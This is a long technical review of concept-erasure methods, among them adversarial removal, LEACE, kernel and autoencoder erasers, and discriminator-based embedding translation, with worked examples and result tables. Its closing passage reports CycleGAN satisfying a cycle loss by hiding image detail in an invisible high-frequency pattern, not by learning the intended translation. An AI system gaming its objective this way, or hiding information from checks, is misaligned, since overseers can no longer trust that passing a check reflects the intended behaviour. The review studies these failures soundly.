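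The paper gives two different gaps between the adversary's and the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race. In the text, the adversary is at 49.0% and the attacker at 56.0%, a difference of 7.0 points, but the results table lists 5.0. The two agree if the table measures distance from chance (50%), which is 1 point for the adversary and 6 for the attacker. Another table in the paper treats accuracies below 50% this way. The gap of 5.0 is the better measure of what the adversary missed, because reversing the answers of a classifier that is right 49% of the time makes it right 51% of the time.

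One possible explanation is that the encoder and adversary overfit, removing the concept only from the tweets they trained on. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and evaluating them on the other 10%. The attackers still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the concept remained even in the encodings of the training tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7%.

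They also looked for the source of the leak by building hybrids of an ordinary encoder and a better-protected one, taking the word embeddings from one and the recurrent layer from the other. The attacker reached 67.8% when the recurrent layer came from the ordinary encoder and 59.3% when the embeddings did, so most of the leakage came through the recurrent layer. Rare words seem to contribute too. Ten attackers agreed most reliably on tweets with less frequent words, perhaps because those words get too few training updates for the adversary to affect them much.

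### Stronger adversaries

The obvious remedy is a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and ensembles of adversaries with different random starting weights. The table gives the attacker's distance from chance in percentage points.

| Adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
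| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Wider, best size | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Wider, worst size | 8.1 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| Best other λ | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Sampling error alone is about half a point with 10,000 tweets, so the small differences mean little. But no setting brought the attacker down to chance, and none was best everywhere. For age, 500 units was the best size, while 5,000 units left slightly more leakage than using no adversary. The ensemble of five was the only change that clearly helped in all three columns.

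Stronger adversaries also make training unstable. The paper reports that task accuracy never rose above 50% when λ was above 5, and for sentiment and race it had already collapsed at 5. With five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs. With ten, the model never learned the task. There was no further improvement from combining the remedies, using deeper adversaries, adding dropout, periodically resetting the adversary's weights, or training the adversary for a while before its gradient reached the encoder.

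Elazar and Goldberg then unbalanced the labels, so that 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. The attacker predicted race with 73.5% accuracy when the encoder was trained without an adversary and 60.6% when it was trained with the standard one. The attacker's own data were balanced, so it couldn't simply infer race from sentiment. Every wider adversary and every other workable λ left the attacker's accuracy above 60.6%. Five adversaries together reduced it to 58.6%.

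### Why an adversary at chance can miss the concept

The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets, so neither capacity nor data explains why it did better. The main remaining difference is that the attacker trained on the output of a frozen encoder, while the adversary's input changed after every step.

The Dirac-GAN from the previous section shows how an adversary's accuracy can average about chance while the concept is still easy to detect. Let θ be the difference between the average representations with and without the concept, and let ψ be the adversary's weight. Without damping, θ and ψ move around a circle. When ψ = 0, the adversary gives every input the same score, but θ is furthest from 0 and the concept is easiest to detect. Over a whole cycle, ψ has the right sign half the time, so the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%. If the encoder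 were frozen at almost any point in the cycle, a new classifier trained on its representations would separate the two groups perfectly.

A second problem arises because real representations have many dimensions, and the reversed gradient only affects features that the current adversary uses. If the adversary relies on a few common dialect words, the encoder can lower its loss by changing how it represents those words, while rarer words and differences in grammar remain readable. When the adversary later learns to use these, the encoder may bring the first features back, because nothing penalizes them any more. Erasing the concept would require defeating every classifier that someone might train later, but the encoder is only trained to defeat the current adversary.

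This explanation fits the results, but Elazar and Goldberg didn't test it. If it is right, ensembles should help, because the encoder has to defeat several adversaries at once, and they did help. Resets and head starts should help only briefly, because the encoder starts moving again. The previous section's test for a lagging critic, which keeps training the adversary while the encoder stays fixed, would check the explanation directly. The gradient penalties also described there would be a natural remedy for the rotation, but Elazar and Goldberg don't report trying them.

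### When the concept classifier uses the wrong features

A second problem would remain even if the adversary kept up perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a concept classifier may rely partly on features that belong to the task. They prove (Lemma 3.1) that this can happen even when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy.

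The lemma concerns a maximum-margin classifier. This is the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest examples, and that distance is the margin. Kumar and colleagues assume that:

- The representation is fixed and cleanly split into concept features and task features.
- The concept features alone separate the examples with the concept from those without it.
- The data are centred at zero, so the boundary passes through the origin.
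- Among the examples closest to the boundary of the best concept-only classifier, the task features also separate the two groups.

The maximum-margin classifier then always gives the task features some weight.

A small example with four inputs shows why. Each input is a pair (concept feature, task feature). The inputs with the concept are (1, 1) and (4, −1), and those without it are (−1, −1) and (−4, 1). The concept feature alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Suppose the concept feature instead has a weight of 0.8 and the task feature a weight of 0.6, which keeps the weight vector at length 1. Then (1, 1) is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 from the boundary, and (4, −1) is 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6 from it. The margin grows from 1 to 1.4, even though accuracy was already perfect.

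The general proof uses the same step. Tilting the weights toward the task features by a small angle a reduces the distance of the closest examples by about a²/2 of its value, but also adds an amount proportional to a, so a small enough tilt increases their distance overall. Examples further away may lose some distance, but if the tilt is small enough, they remain further away than the closest examples were originally.

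The adversarial classifier penalizes the encoder for representing task features that merely correlate with the concept. Conversely, a task classifier can increase its margin by using the concept.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in which the task is to predict a person's profession and the concept to remove is gender. The encoder must reduce the two features to one number by projecting them onto a line. One projection keeps only profession, while a slanted one mixes in gender. Both give 100% accuracy on profession and 50% on gender, but training selects the slanted projection because it has the larger margin for profession.

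The example above also applies here, with profession as the first coordinate and gender as the second. With the slanted weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the task margin is again 1.4 instead of 1. The adversary's accuracy doesn't change, because a linear adversary without an offset can only use the sign of the projection's output. Both projections classify profession perfectly, so the sign is the profession label, which matches gender half the time. Yet the slanted projection depends heavily on gender. For someone whose profession feature is 1, changing the gender feature from 1 to −1 lowers the output from 1.4 to 0.2.

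(A nonlinear attacker could recover gender from either projection in this example, because the size of the profession feature happens to give it away. Its accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two projections either.)

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under a further condition, the slanted projection also does better on the full adversarial objective, so adding the adversary's loss to the encoder's training doesn't fix the problem.

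### Do the assumptions hold?

Some of these assumptions make the result stronger. A representation that already separates concept from task is the easiest case for an eraser, so failure there makes success in harder cases less likely. Other assumptions limit how far the result applies. The theorem on adversarial removal covers only changes to a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, whereas real adversarial training changes the whole network. Training with cross-entropy approaches the maximum-margin classifier only if the data are separable and training continues for a very long time. The tweets weren't close to separable, since the sentiment classifier was right only about two thirds of the time. The condition on the closest examples is also fragile. If the concept has a single feature, one counterexample among those examples violates the condition, and the classifier then doesn't use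 the concept.

Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments without these assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the two kinds of tweet data and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For MultiNLI, the task was to predict whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They varied κ, the share of examples on which the task and concept labels agree, and chose the adversary weight that best removed the concept.

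To measure whether the task classifier still used the concept, they looked at the examples that break the usual correlation. If A is the classifier's accuracy on these and A* is that of a classifier trained without access to the correlation, the spuriousness score is

|1 − A/A*|.

A score of 0 means that the two do equally well. The score can also rise if adversarial training hurts performance on the task in some other way, so it isn't a pure measure of reliance on the concept. But on artificial text, Kumar and colleagues could test reliance directly by editing the concept and seeing how the prediction changed, and the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that test.

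On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above 0. On both tweet data sets, it didn't change the score significantly. On the artificial text, the adversarially trained classifier used the concept, although the ordinary one didn't use it at all. Kumar and colleagues also started adversarial training from a MultiNLI classifier that barely used the concept, and its spuriousness score rose during training. A useful sanity check for any eraser is therefore to apply it to a classifier that ignores the concept and see whether the classifier still ignores it.

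The MultiNLI results also show that 50% is the wrong target for the adversary's accuracy when the task and concept labels are correlated. The adversary's accuracy levelled off in line with κ. If the labels agree on 80% of examples, a representation containing only perfect task information still predicts the concept 80% of the time. Pushing the adversary's accuracy below 80% damages the task, but reaching 80% doesn't prove that the concept's own features are gone.

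Kumar and colleagues object to Elazar and Goldberg's test because a concept can be present in a representation without affecting the task classifier's output. Which test is right depends on the purpose. If the representation will be shared and the concept is private, any leakage is a failure. If only the task classifier's decisions matter, the test should measure whether they change with the concept.

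### Later comparisons

The tweet experiment used a small recurrent network, and the lemma describes linear layers, so neither shows how well newer adversarial erasers work. Akbari and colleagues included a newer one, Adversarial Scrubbing, in their comparison. It fine-tunes a pretrained language model against an adversary. They attacked each eraser's output with ten classifiers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with curved boundaries) and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached.

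On fine-tuned BERT, another pretrained language model, attackers trying to recover the erased concept still scored 12 to 14 points above chance against the best of five older methods. Adversarial Scrubbing was one of the five, so it did no better. The concepts were race in two sets of tweets and gender in short biographies. Akbari and colleagues' own eraser, which replaces the adversary with a kernel measure of dependence, reduced the same attackers' scores to close to chance.

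Akbari and colleagues also found a case in which the neural attackers missed information that was still present. On the output of a simplified version of their eraser, the neural attackers stayed at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. Compressing the representation to fewer dimensions allowed the neural attackers to do about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had been there, but the networks had trouble learning to use it. An adversary inside the training loop can have the same trouble, and then its reversed gradient is of little use to the encoder.

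### Erasing concepts from image generators

The same method can remove a concept from a generator's outputs. *FADE* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. In each round, the model generates images from prompts that name the concept, such as "a photo of an airplane", and from matching prompts without it. A discriminator learns to tell the two groups of images apart, and the model learns to make images in the first group that the discriminator classifies as concept-free. A second loss keeps the early steps for neutral prompts close to the original model's, and training mainly changes the weights most involved in producing the concept.

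Fu and colleagues prove that if the discriminator is ideal and training reaches equilibrium, the images carry no information about whether the prompt named the concept. This is the earlier result on optimal classifiers applied to images. In practice, the discriminator is a fairly small network, and training stops once its output stays near 0.5 for both groups, the same signal that was misleading in the tweet experiment.

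Fu and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect erasure. If the discriminator can't exceed 55% accuracy, the probability of any event, such as an airplane appearing in the image, differs by at most 0.1 between the two kinds of prompt. This holds only if the discriminator is the best possible classifier, whose accuracy on balanced data is one half plus half the largest such difference. Any other classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit on that difference. For example, the tweet attacker's 59.7% accuracy on unseen data means that the probability of some event differed by at least 0.19 between the two racial groups, even though the adversary's accuracy had been near chance. The theorem also covers only the kinds of prompt used in training, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual prompt might still bring the concept back.

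The method works very well by the paper's own measure. On Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, pretrained recognizers detected the target object in 99.1% of images before erasure and in none afterward. They detected the target celebrity in 0.4% of images after erasure. Without the discriminator, the rates after erasure were 7.8% for the object and 12.5% for the celebrity, so the adversarial part clearly helped. A recognizer tests whether a picture visibly shows the concept, which may be all that matters for blocking unwanted images. Testing the theorem's stronger claim, that no trace of the concept remains, would require training a new classifier on the edited model's images.

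## Removing a concept without an adversary

A trained adversary is rarely at its optimum while the encoder keeps changing. But if we limit what the adversary can compute, we can often write down its best response and replace the game with a formula or an ordinary minimization. The methods in this section take a finished representation and learn a function that edits it. Each guarantee, however, covers only the adversaries whose best response has been worked out.

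### Restricting both players

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, keep the game but make both players linear. The eraser can only apply an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions from the representation x. The adversary can only predict the concept y from a weighted sum θᵀPx. The adversary chooses θ to minimize the total loss, and the eraser chooses P to maximize it:

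min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(y, θᵀPx)

With squared error as the loss, this game has an exact solution. If the data are centred at zero, deleting one direction, v = Σ yx, the covariance between the representation and the concept, is enough to prevent the adversary from doing better than a constant guess. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear predictor, deletes the direction of its weights and repeats. Its first direction is generally not v, so it may delete more dimensions than necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues also solve the game exactly for Rayleigh-quotient losses, such as that of partial least squares. For these losses, the eraser deletes the k leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the data.

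Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution for logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no concepts. One difficulty is that the average of two projections usually isn't a projection, so the set of allowed erasers isn't convex. Their method, R-LACE, enlarges the set to include erasers that delete a direction only partly. It alternates gradient steps on θ and P, moving P back into the enlarged set after each step. They describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, which would rule out bad local equilibria, but for a fixed θ the logistic loss is convex in P, not concave. R-LACE is therefore practical but isn't guaranteed to find the best eraser.

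### The formula for linear erasure

A year later, *LEACE* (2023) made this game unnecessary. It proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a concept from a representation if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, every unit of the representation has zero covariance with the concept. This result holds for all convex losses, including the logistic loss.

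If the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Replacing every representation with its class average cannot raise a linear predictor's mean loss, and when the averages are equal, this makes every input the same vector, so a constant guess is optimal. Conversely, if a constant guess minimizes the cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights must be zero. That gradient is proportional to the difference between class averages, so the averages must be equal. For a binary concept, the direction v from the regression game is also proportional to this difference, so deleting it keeps logistic regression from beating a constant guess too.

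Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that changes the representation least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, and W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. If the concept is binary, c is its covariance with the representation and Σ is the (invertible) covariance matrix of the representation, the formula reduces to

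r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The fraction is the best linear estimate of the concept, up to scale, and LEACE subtracts it along c. Among all affine maps that bring the covariance to zero, this one has the smallest mean squared change under any distance defined by an inner product, including ordinary distance.

A small example shows what the whitening is for. Let s be +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let u be an unrelated feature that is also +1 or −1. The representation has two units, (s + u, u), and all four combinations of s and u are equally common. Only the first unit covaries with the concept, so c points along it. An orthogonal projection would set that unit to zero. LEACE instead estimates the concept as the first unit minus the second, which is exactly s, and subtracts this from the first unit, leaving u.

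| Concept | Original | After LEACE | After orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Present | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Absent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Absent | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both edits give the two groups the same average, but the mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the projection.

Fitting LEACE takes one pass over labelled data, with no learning rate to tune and no risk of failing to converge. Applying it later requires no labels. However, the guarantee holds exactly only on the data used for the fit. On new data, the class averages differ slightly, and the squared difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

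If the representation is in the middle of a deep network, the nonlinear layers after it may make the concept readable again. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser at every layer in turn.

### What equal averages leave behind

LEACE fails on the earlier example in which two units, a and b, are each +1 or −1 and the concept is present when their signs agree. Both groups average (0, 0), so c is zero and LEACE changes nothing. A network with two hidden units, max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b), can still recover the concept perfectly, because the hidden units sum to 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ.

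The same thing happens with real data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image encoders. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear attacker had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers reached about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Testing LEACE with a linear probe on the data used to fit it is pointless, because the probe can't succeed.

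### Measuring dependence with a kernel

Protection against nonlinear attackers requires a measure of dependence that goes beyond averages. Two variables are independent exactly when no function of one correlates with any function of the other. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) turns this into a number by adding up squared covariances between smooth functions of the two variables. A kernel, which scores how similar two inputs are, determines what counts as smooth. The estimate from n examples is

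HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²

where K contains the similarities between all pairs of representations, L contains those between their concept labels, and H subtracts averages. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off with distance, the true value is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

For a binary concept with the usual label encoding, HSIC is proportional to another common measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

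MMD² = average similarity within one group + average similarity within the other − 2 × average similarity across groups.

If similarity is the inner product, MMD² is the squared distance between the two class averages, and setting it to zero gives the condition for LEACE. A Gaussian kernel can also detect other differences between the classes. In the example with the two signs, if the similarity of two points at distance d is exp(−d²/4), the average similarity is 0.57 within each class, counting each point's similarity to itself, and 0.37 across classes. MMD² is therefore 0.40, even though the class averages are equal.

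A kernel measure is like an adversary that is always at its optimum, because its formula already includes the best response. The encoder can minimize the measure directly, so there is no second network that could lag behind the encoder.

But an encoder can still lower MMD² under a fixed kernel without removing the concept. If it shrinks the two units from ±1 to ±0.1, all similarities come close to 1 and MMD² drops from 0.40 to about 0.0001, yet any attacker could scale the units back up. The kernel methods below that train nonlinear encoders normalize the representation to prevent this. A very wide kernel misses fine differences and a very narrow one responds to noise, so a common default is to set the width to the median or mean distance between examples.

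### Three ways to keep the rest

An eraser also has to preserve information, and the nonlinear methods differ mainly in how they do this.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match densities by learning an orthogonal projection that minimizes the MMD between groups. They choose in advance how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information. Because minimizing the MMD doesn't make the class averages exactly equal, they recommend applying an orthogonal version of LEACE first. In the example with the two signs, a projection can keep a and delete b. This is the best any eraser could do, because the representation holds two bits and one of them is the concept.

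Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, allows nonlinear edits and alternates two steps:

1. Train a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and both the original representation and its current input. If task labels are available, the loss also rewards dependence on them.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and solve an eigenvalue problem. This finds functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information to keep and not at all with the concept. Their values become the input for the next round.

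The second step is there because HSIC sums many components into one number, so the encoder can drop the weak ones with little effect on its loss. Akbari and colleagues also tried a single long training run with encoders of one and four hidden layers. Even without an adversary, accuracy on both the concept and the task fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete.

The last part of the concept took the longest to remove. On BERT representations of short biographies, lowering an attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

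*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* replaces these steps with an autoencoder. An encoder maps x to an erased representation z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. The loss is

squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c).

The decoder receives the concept separately, so z doesn't need to contain it. Because z depends only on x, the information that z holds about x splits into what z reveals about c and what it reveals about x once c is known. If z is independent of c, the first part is zero, and

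I(x; z) = H(x|c) − H(x|z, c).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about x that remains when the decoder has both z and c, which is zero if reconstruction is perfect. Good reconstruction is therefore the right goal for keeping information. HSIC is the wrong goal because rescaling z changes HSIC without changing the information.

The main theorem also assumes that x combines the concept with independent content, and that no two combinations give the same x. The theorem describes any solution with perfect reconstruction and full independence, but it doesn't show that training reaches one.

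### Utility and remaining leakage

The clearest comparison is on the biographies, where gender is the concept to remove and profession (28 classes) is the task. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. The table compares profession accuracy at points where an attacker predicts gender about equally well after either method. Obliviator's two figures give the range across its versions with and without profession labels, which the autoencoder never uses.

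| Language model | Attacker's gender accuracy | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Before erasure, profession accuracy was about 80% for BERT and 85% for DeepSeek. The autoencoder was also faster. Its longest run on BERT took 549 seconds, compared with about 1,500 for 15 rounds of Obliviator.

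The evidence against adversarial training is less direct. In the previous section's comparison, Akbari and colleagues tested only one adversarial method, and only on fine-tuned BERT. There, it left much more of the concept readable than Obliviator did. None of these papers compares the autoencoder with an adversary trained on the same representations.

The autoencoder does not erase everything either. After it was used to erase race from representations of tweets, a neural attacker predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%, where chance was 50.1%. If the erased representation were independent of race, a statistical test would reject independence for about one sample in 20. The test rejected it for 13 of 20 samples of 5,000 tweets but for none of 20 samples of 1,000, so a small sample can hide incomplete erasure.

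### When the concept and the task are correlated

Erasing a concept reduces task performance much more when the concept and the task are correlated. Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator to repeat Elazar and Goldberg's test on unbalanced tweets. They raised the share of each sentiment's tweets that came from its more common racial group from 50%, where race and sentiment are unlinked, to 80%.

| Share | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | With race accuracy at 65% | With race accuracy at 55% |
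|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

They attribute the loss to a biased estimate of HSIC, but the correlation between race and sentiment could explain much of it. Suppose the test tweets are equally unbalanced and a sentiment classifier's errors are unrelated to race. At a share of 80%, a classifier that is right about sentiment 58% of the time then predicts race correctly 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2, or about 55%, of the time. Higher sentiment accuracy would push race accuracy above the limit.

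*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* simulates a concept that depends to a varying degree on one of three hidden features. The autoencoder kept the attacker's accuracy at chance throughout and preserved the two unrelated features almost perfectly, but it lost more of the third as that feature's link to the concept grew. Some of the overlap between concept and task may come from the representation rather than from a real relationship between them. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first separate the concept from the task in the representation and then apply existing erasers. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 21.9 points on average, with similar leakage.

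### Guarded overall, readable within each class

When the task and the concept are correlated, it's also unclear what erasure should achieve. He and colleagues prove that, in this case, a representation that still carries a linear signal for the task can't be linearly guarded against the concept both overall and within each task class.

Erasing an attribute from a score overall can create leakage within each class. Suppose a task score averages 1 for patients with a disease and 0 for patients without it, whether or not they have a private attribute. If 80% of people with the attribute have the disease and 20% of those without it do, the two groups average 0.8 and 0.2. Overall guardedness requires equal averages, so the eraser has to shift one group by 0.6 relative to the other. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the groups had equal averages before the shift but now differ by 0.6, so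 anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can use the score to help infer the attribute.

Full statistical independence has the same problem. If a representation is independent of the concept but informative about a task correlated with it, the representation must reveal something about the concept once the task label is known. This can happen even when the task and concept are uncorrelated. Suppose they are independent fair coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation alone reveals nothing about the concept, but together with the task label it determines the concept.

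He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest radiographs. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the covariance with the attribute within each task class but keeps the overall association between the attribute and the task. They report results as AUROCs.

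| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. An ordinary audit would miss this leak because the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886, and an attacker without the diagnosis scores lower than that. LEACE mainly hurt the linear classifier's performance. The task-conditional version avoided about three quarters of that loss without leaking noticeably more, but neither version stopped nonlinear attackers.

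The advantage depends on a strong correlation between the attributes. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, most of them weakly correlated, the advantage was not statistically significant after the study's correction.

SPLINCE, another linear eraser, removes the covariance with the concept while keeping the covariance with the task label unchanged. This doesn't resolve the conflict either, because SPLINCE keeps the task signal while also enforcing overall guardedness. For a binary concept, SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction, so a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. On the radiographs, the results for retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE is therefore mainly worth considering when the downstream classifier can't be changed.

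### Choosing between a formula, a kernel and an adversary

The choice depends first on what might read the concept from the representation. LEACE is the obvious choice if only a linear layer or linear probe will use the representation and there are many more examples than dimensions. The task-conditional version is better if the reader may also have access to a task label that correlates strongly with the concept, but it needs enough examples of every combination of task and concept. The radiograph data had only about 100 fitting examples with a tube but no collapsed lung, while the representation had 768 dimensions. In that group, the linear attacker did slightly better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE.

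Defending against nonlinear attackers calls for a kernel method, and the autoencoder currently has the best published results. It needs more data and computation than LEACE, and its batches contained 16,384 examples. It also enforces only overall independence, so the concept can still leak within task classes. He et al. offer no nonlinear eraser that prevents this, and they suggest restricting access to the data where such leakage matters.

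Even if the encoder can be retrained, a kernel method is worth trying before an adversary. One option is to fine-tune the encoder on the task and then erase the concept from its output, as Akbari and colleagues did with BERT. HSIC is also differentiable, so it could replace the adversary in the encoder's loss.

A trained adversary makes most sense when no simple kernel captures the concept. A Gaussian kernel on raw images compares them pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to tell whether both show an airplane, whereas a discriminator can learn the relevant features. Elazar and Goldberg's result still applies, so the adversary's low accuracy isn't evidence of erasure. Kernel methods also need to be tested with newly trained attackers, preferably of several types, as the nearest-neighbour result on tweets shows.

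## Matching a target distribution with a discriminator

Concept erasure makes two groups of representations match. The same kind of critic can also make a network's outputs match a target produced by another model or a group of people. Researchers use discriminators this way for both vectors and language model answers.

### Translating between embedding spaces

A text embedding model turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. Two such models give the same text unrelated vectors, but ordinary regression can fit a translation between them if both models' vectors are available for the same texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec for the harder case without such pairs. It needs only a collection of vectors from each model, and the two collections can come from different texts.

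Each embedding model has an input adapter, a small network that maps its vectors into a shared space, and an output adapter that maps them back. A single network between the adapters processes the vectors in the shared space. To translate from model 1 to model 2, a vector goes through model 1's input adapter, the shared network and model 2's output adapter. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss uses four discriminators. Two of them compare translated vectors with real ones, one for each embedding model. The other two work in the shared space and make the vectors from both models follow the same distribution there.
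- The reconstruction loss requires a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model to come out unchanged.
- The cycle loss is ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², where F₁ translates from model 1 to model 2 and F₂ translates back.
- The last loss keeps the similarities between translated vectors consistent with those in the target space.

The adversarial loss alone isn't enough, because matching a distribution doesn't determine which vector maps to which. Even all four losses together may not determine this. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and in both spaces half of the numbers are +1 and half are −1. A translator that flips every sign may get every translation wrong, yet it matches the target distribution perfectly and preserves every product between two embeddings. Its cycle loss is also zero, because flipping twice restores the original. The losses can only identify the right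 translation if the distribution of vectors has no such symmetry and has nearly the same shape in both spaces. Jha and colleagues conjecture that models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge to a shared geometry.

The test used batches of 8,192 new texts. A translation counted as correct if it was closer to the true embedding of its text than to any other embedding in the batch. The comparison method was optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It had the easier task because its two sets contained embeddings of the same texts.

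When two embedding models had the same underlying architecture, optimal transport matched every text correctly, and even leaving the vectors untranslated matched at least 99% correctly. With different architectures, vec2vec matched 82% to 100% of texts correctly and optimal transport about 0%. Average cosine similarity to the true embedding would have hidden this failure. For one pair of models, it was 0.87 for vec2vec and 0.85 for optimal transport, but their accuracies were 95% and 0%. Embeddings from one model have a large component in common, so a vector near their average is fairly similar to all of them.

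Training was fragile. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to 0% when Jha and colleagues removed any one of the cycle loss, the similarity loss or the shared-space discriminators. They also trained 15 translators from different random starting weights for each of two other pairs. Within ten passes through the data, 14 translators reached 80% accuracy for the pair of related models, but only 3 did for the unrelated pair. The main results come from the best of several runs. Someone without paired data couldn't measure accuracy and would have to choose the best run in some other way.

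### The same translation without an adversary

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, guessed that the translation is close to a rotation and looked for one directly:

1. Center the vectors in each space and scale them to length 1.
2. Group each space's vectors into 20 clusters. Match the clusters across spaces by comparing how similar the clusters within each space are to one another. Repeat this 30 times, because a single matching is noisy.
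3. Describe every vector by its similarities to the matched clusters. These descriptions are comparable across spaces, so each vector in the first space can get a provisional partner, the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the second.
4. Compute the rotation that best maps the vectors to their partners. This step has an exact formula.
5. Apply the rotation, find better partners and recompute it, many times over.

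The table shows the range of accuracies across pairs of text embedding models. Dar took the vec2vec figures from the original paper.

| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different architectures | 82–100% | 96–100% | about 0% |
| Training vectors per model | 1,000,000 | about 26,000 | – |
| Time per pair | 1–7 days on a GPU | under 10 minutes on a CPU | – |

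Three runs of mini-vec2vec on each pair gave almost identical accuracies. Dar found failures on only one pair of models, and those runs still reached about 90%. For these models, adversarial training was a compute-intensive and unreliable way to find a nearly linear map.

A rotation needs two spaces of equal dimension, and Dar's results cover only five text models that meet this condition. vec2vec also translated between text models with 768 and 2,560 dimensions, with about 90% accuracy among 1,024 candidates. For CLIP, which was trained on both images and text, vec2vec's accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. An adversary may still be useful for such pairs, but as with erasure, the simpler method is worth trying first.

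### Meeting a cycle loss by hiding information

vec2vec borrows its cycle loss from image translation, where it had already produced a famous failure. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, learns to turn images of one kind into another without paired examples. A discriminator checks that the translated image looks like a real member of the target class, and the cycle loss checks that a second network can recover the original from it.

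*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) examined a model that turned aerial photographs into maps and back. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the exact photograph can't be recovered from an ordinary map. The model could still recover it because the first network had learned to encode the missing detail in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern, which was invisible to people but which the second network could decode. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the model met the cycle loss without learning the intended translation, in which a certain cluster of pixels represents a building.

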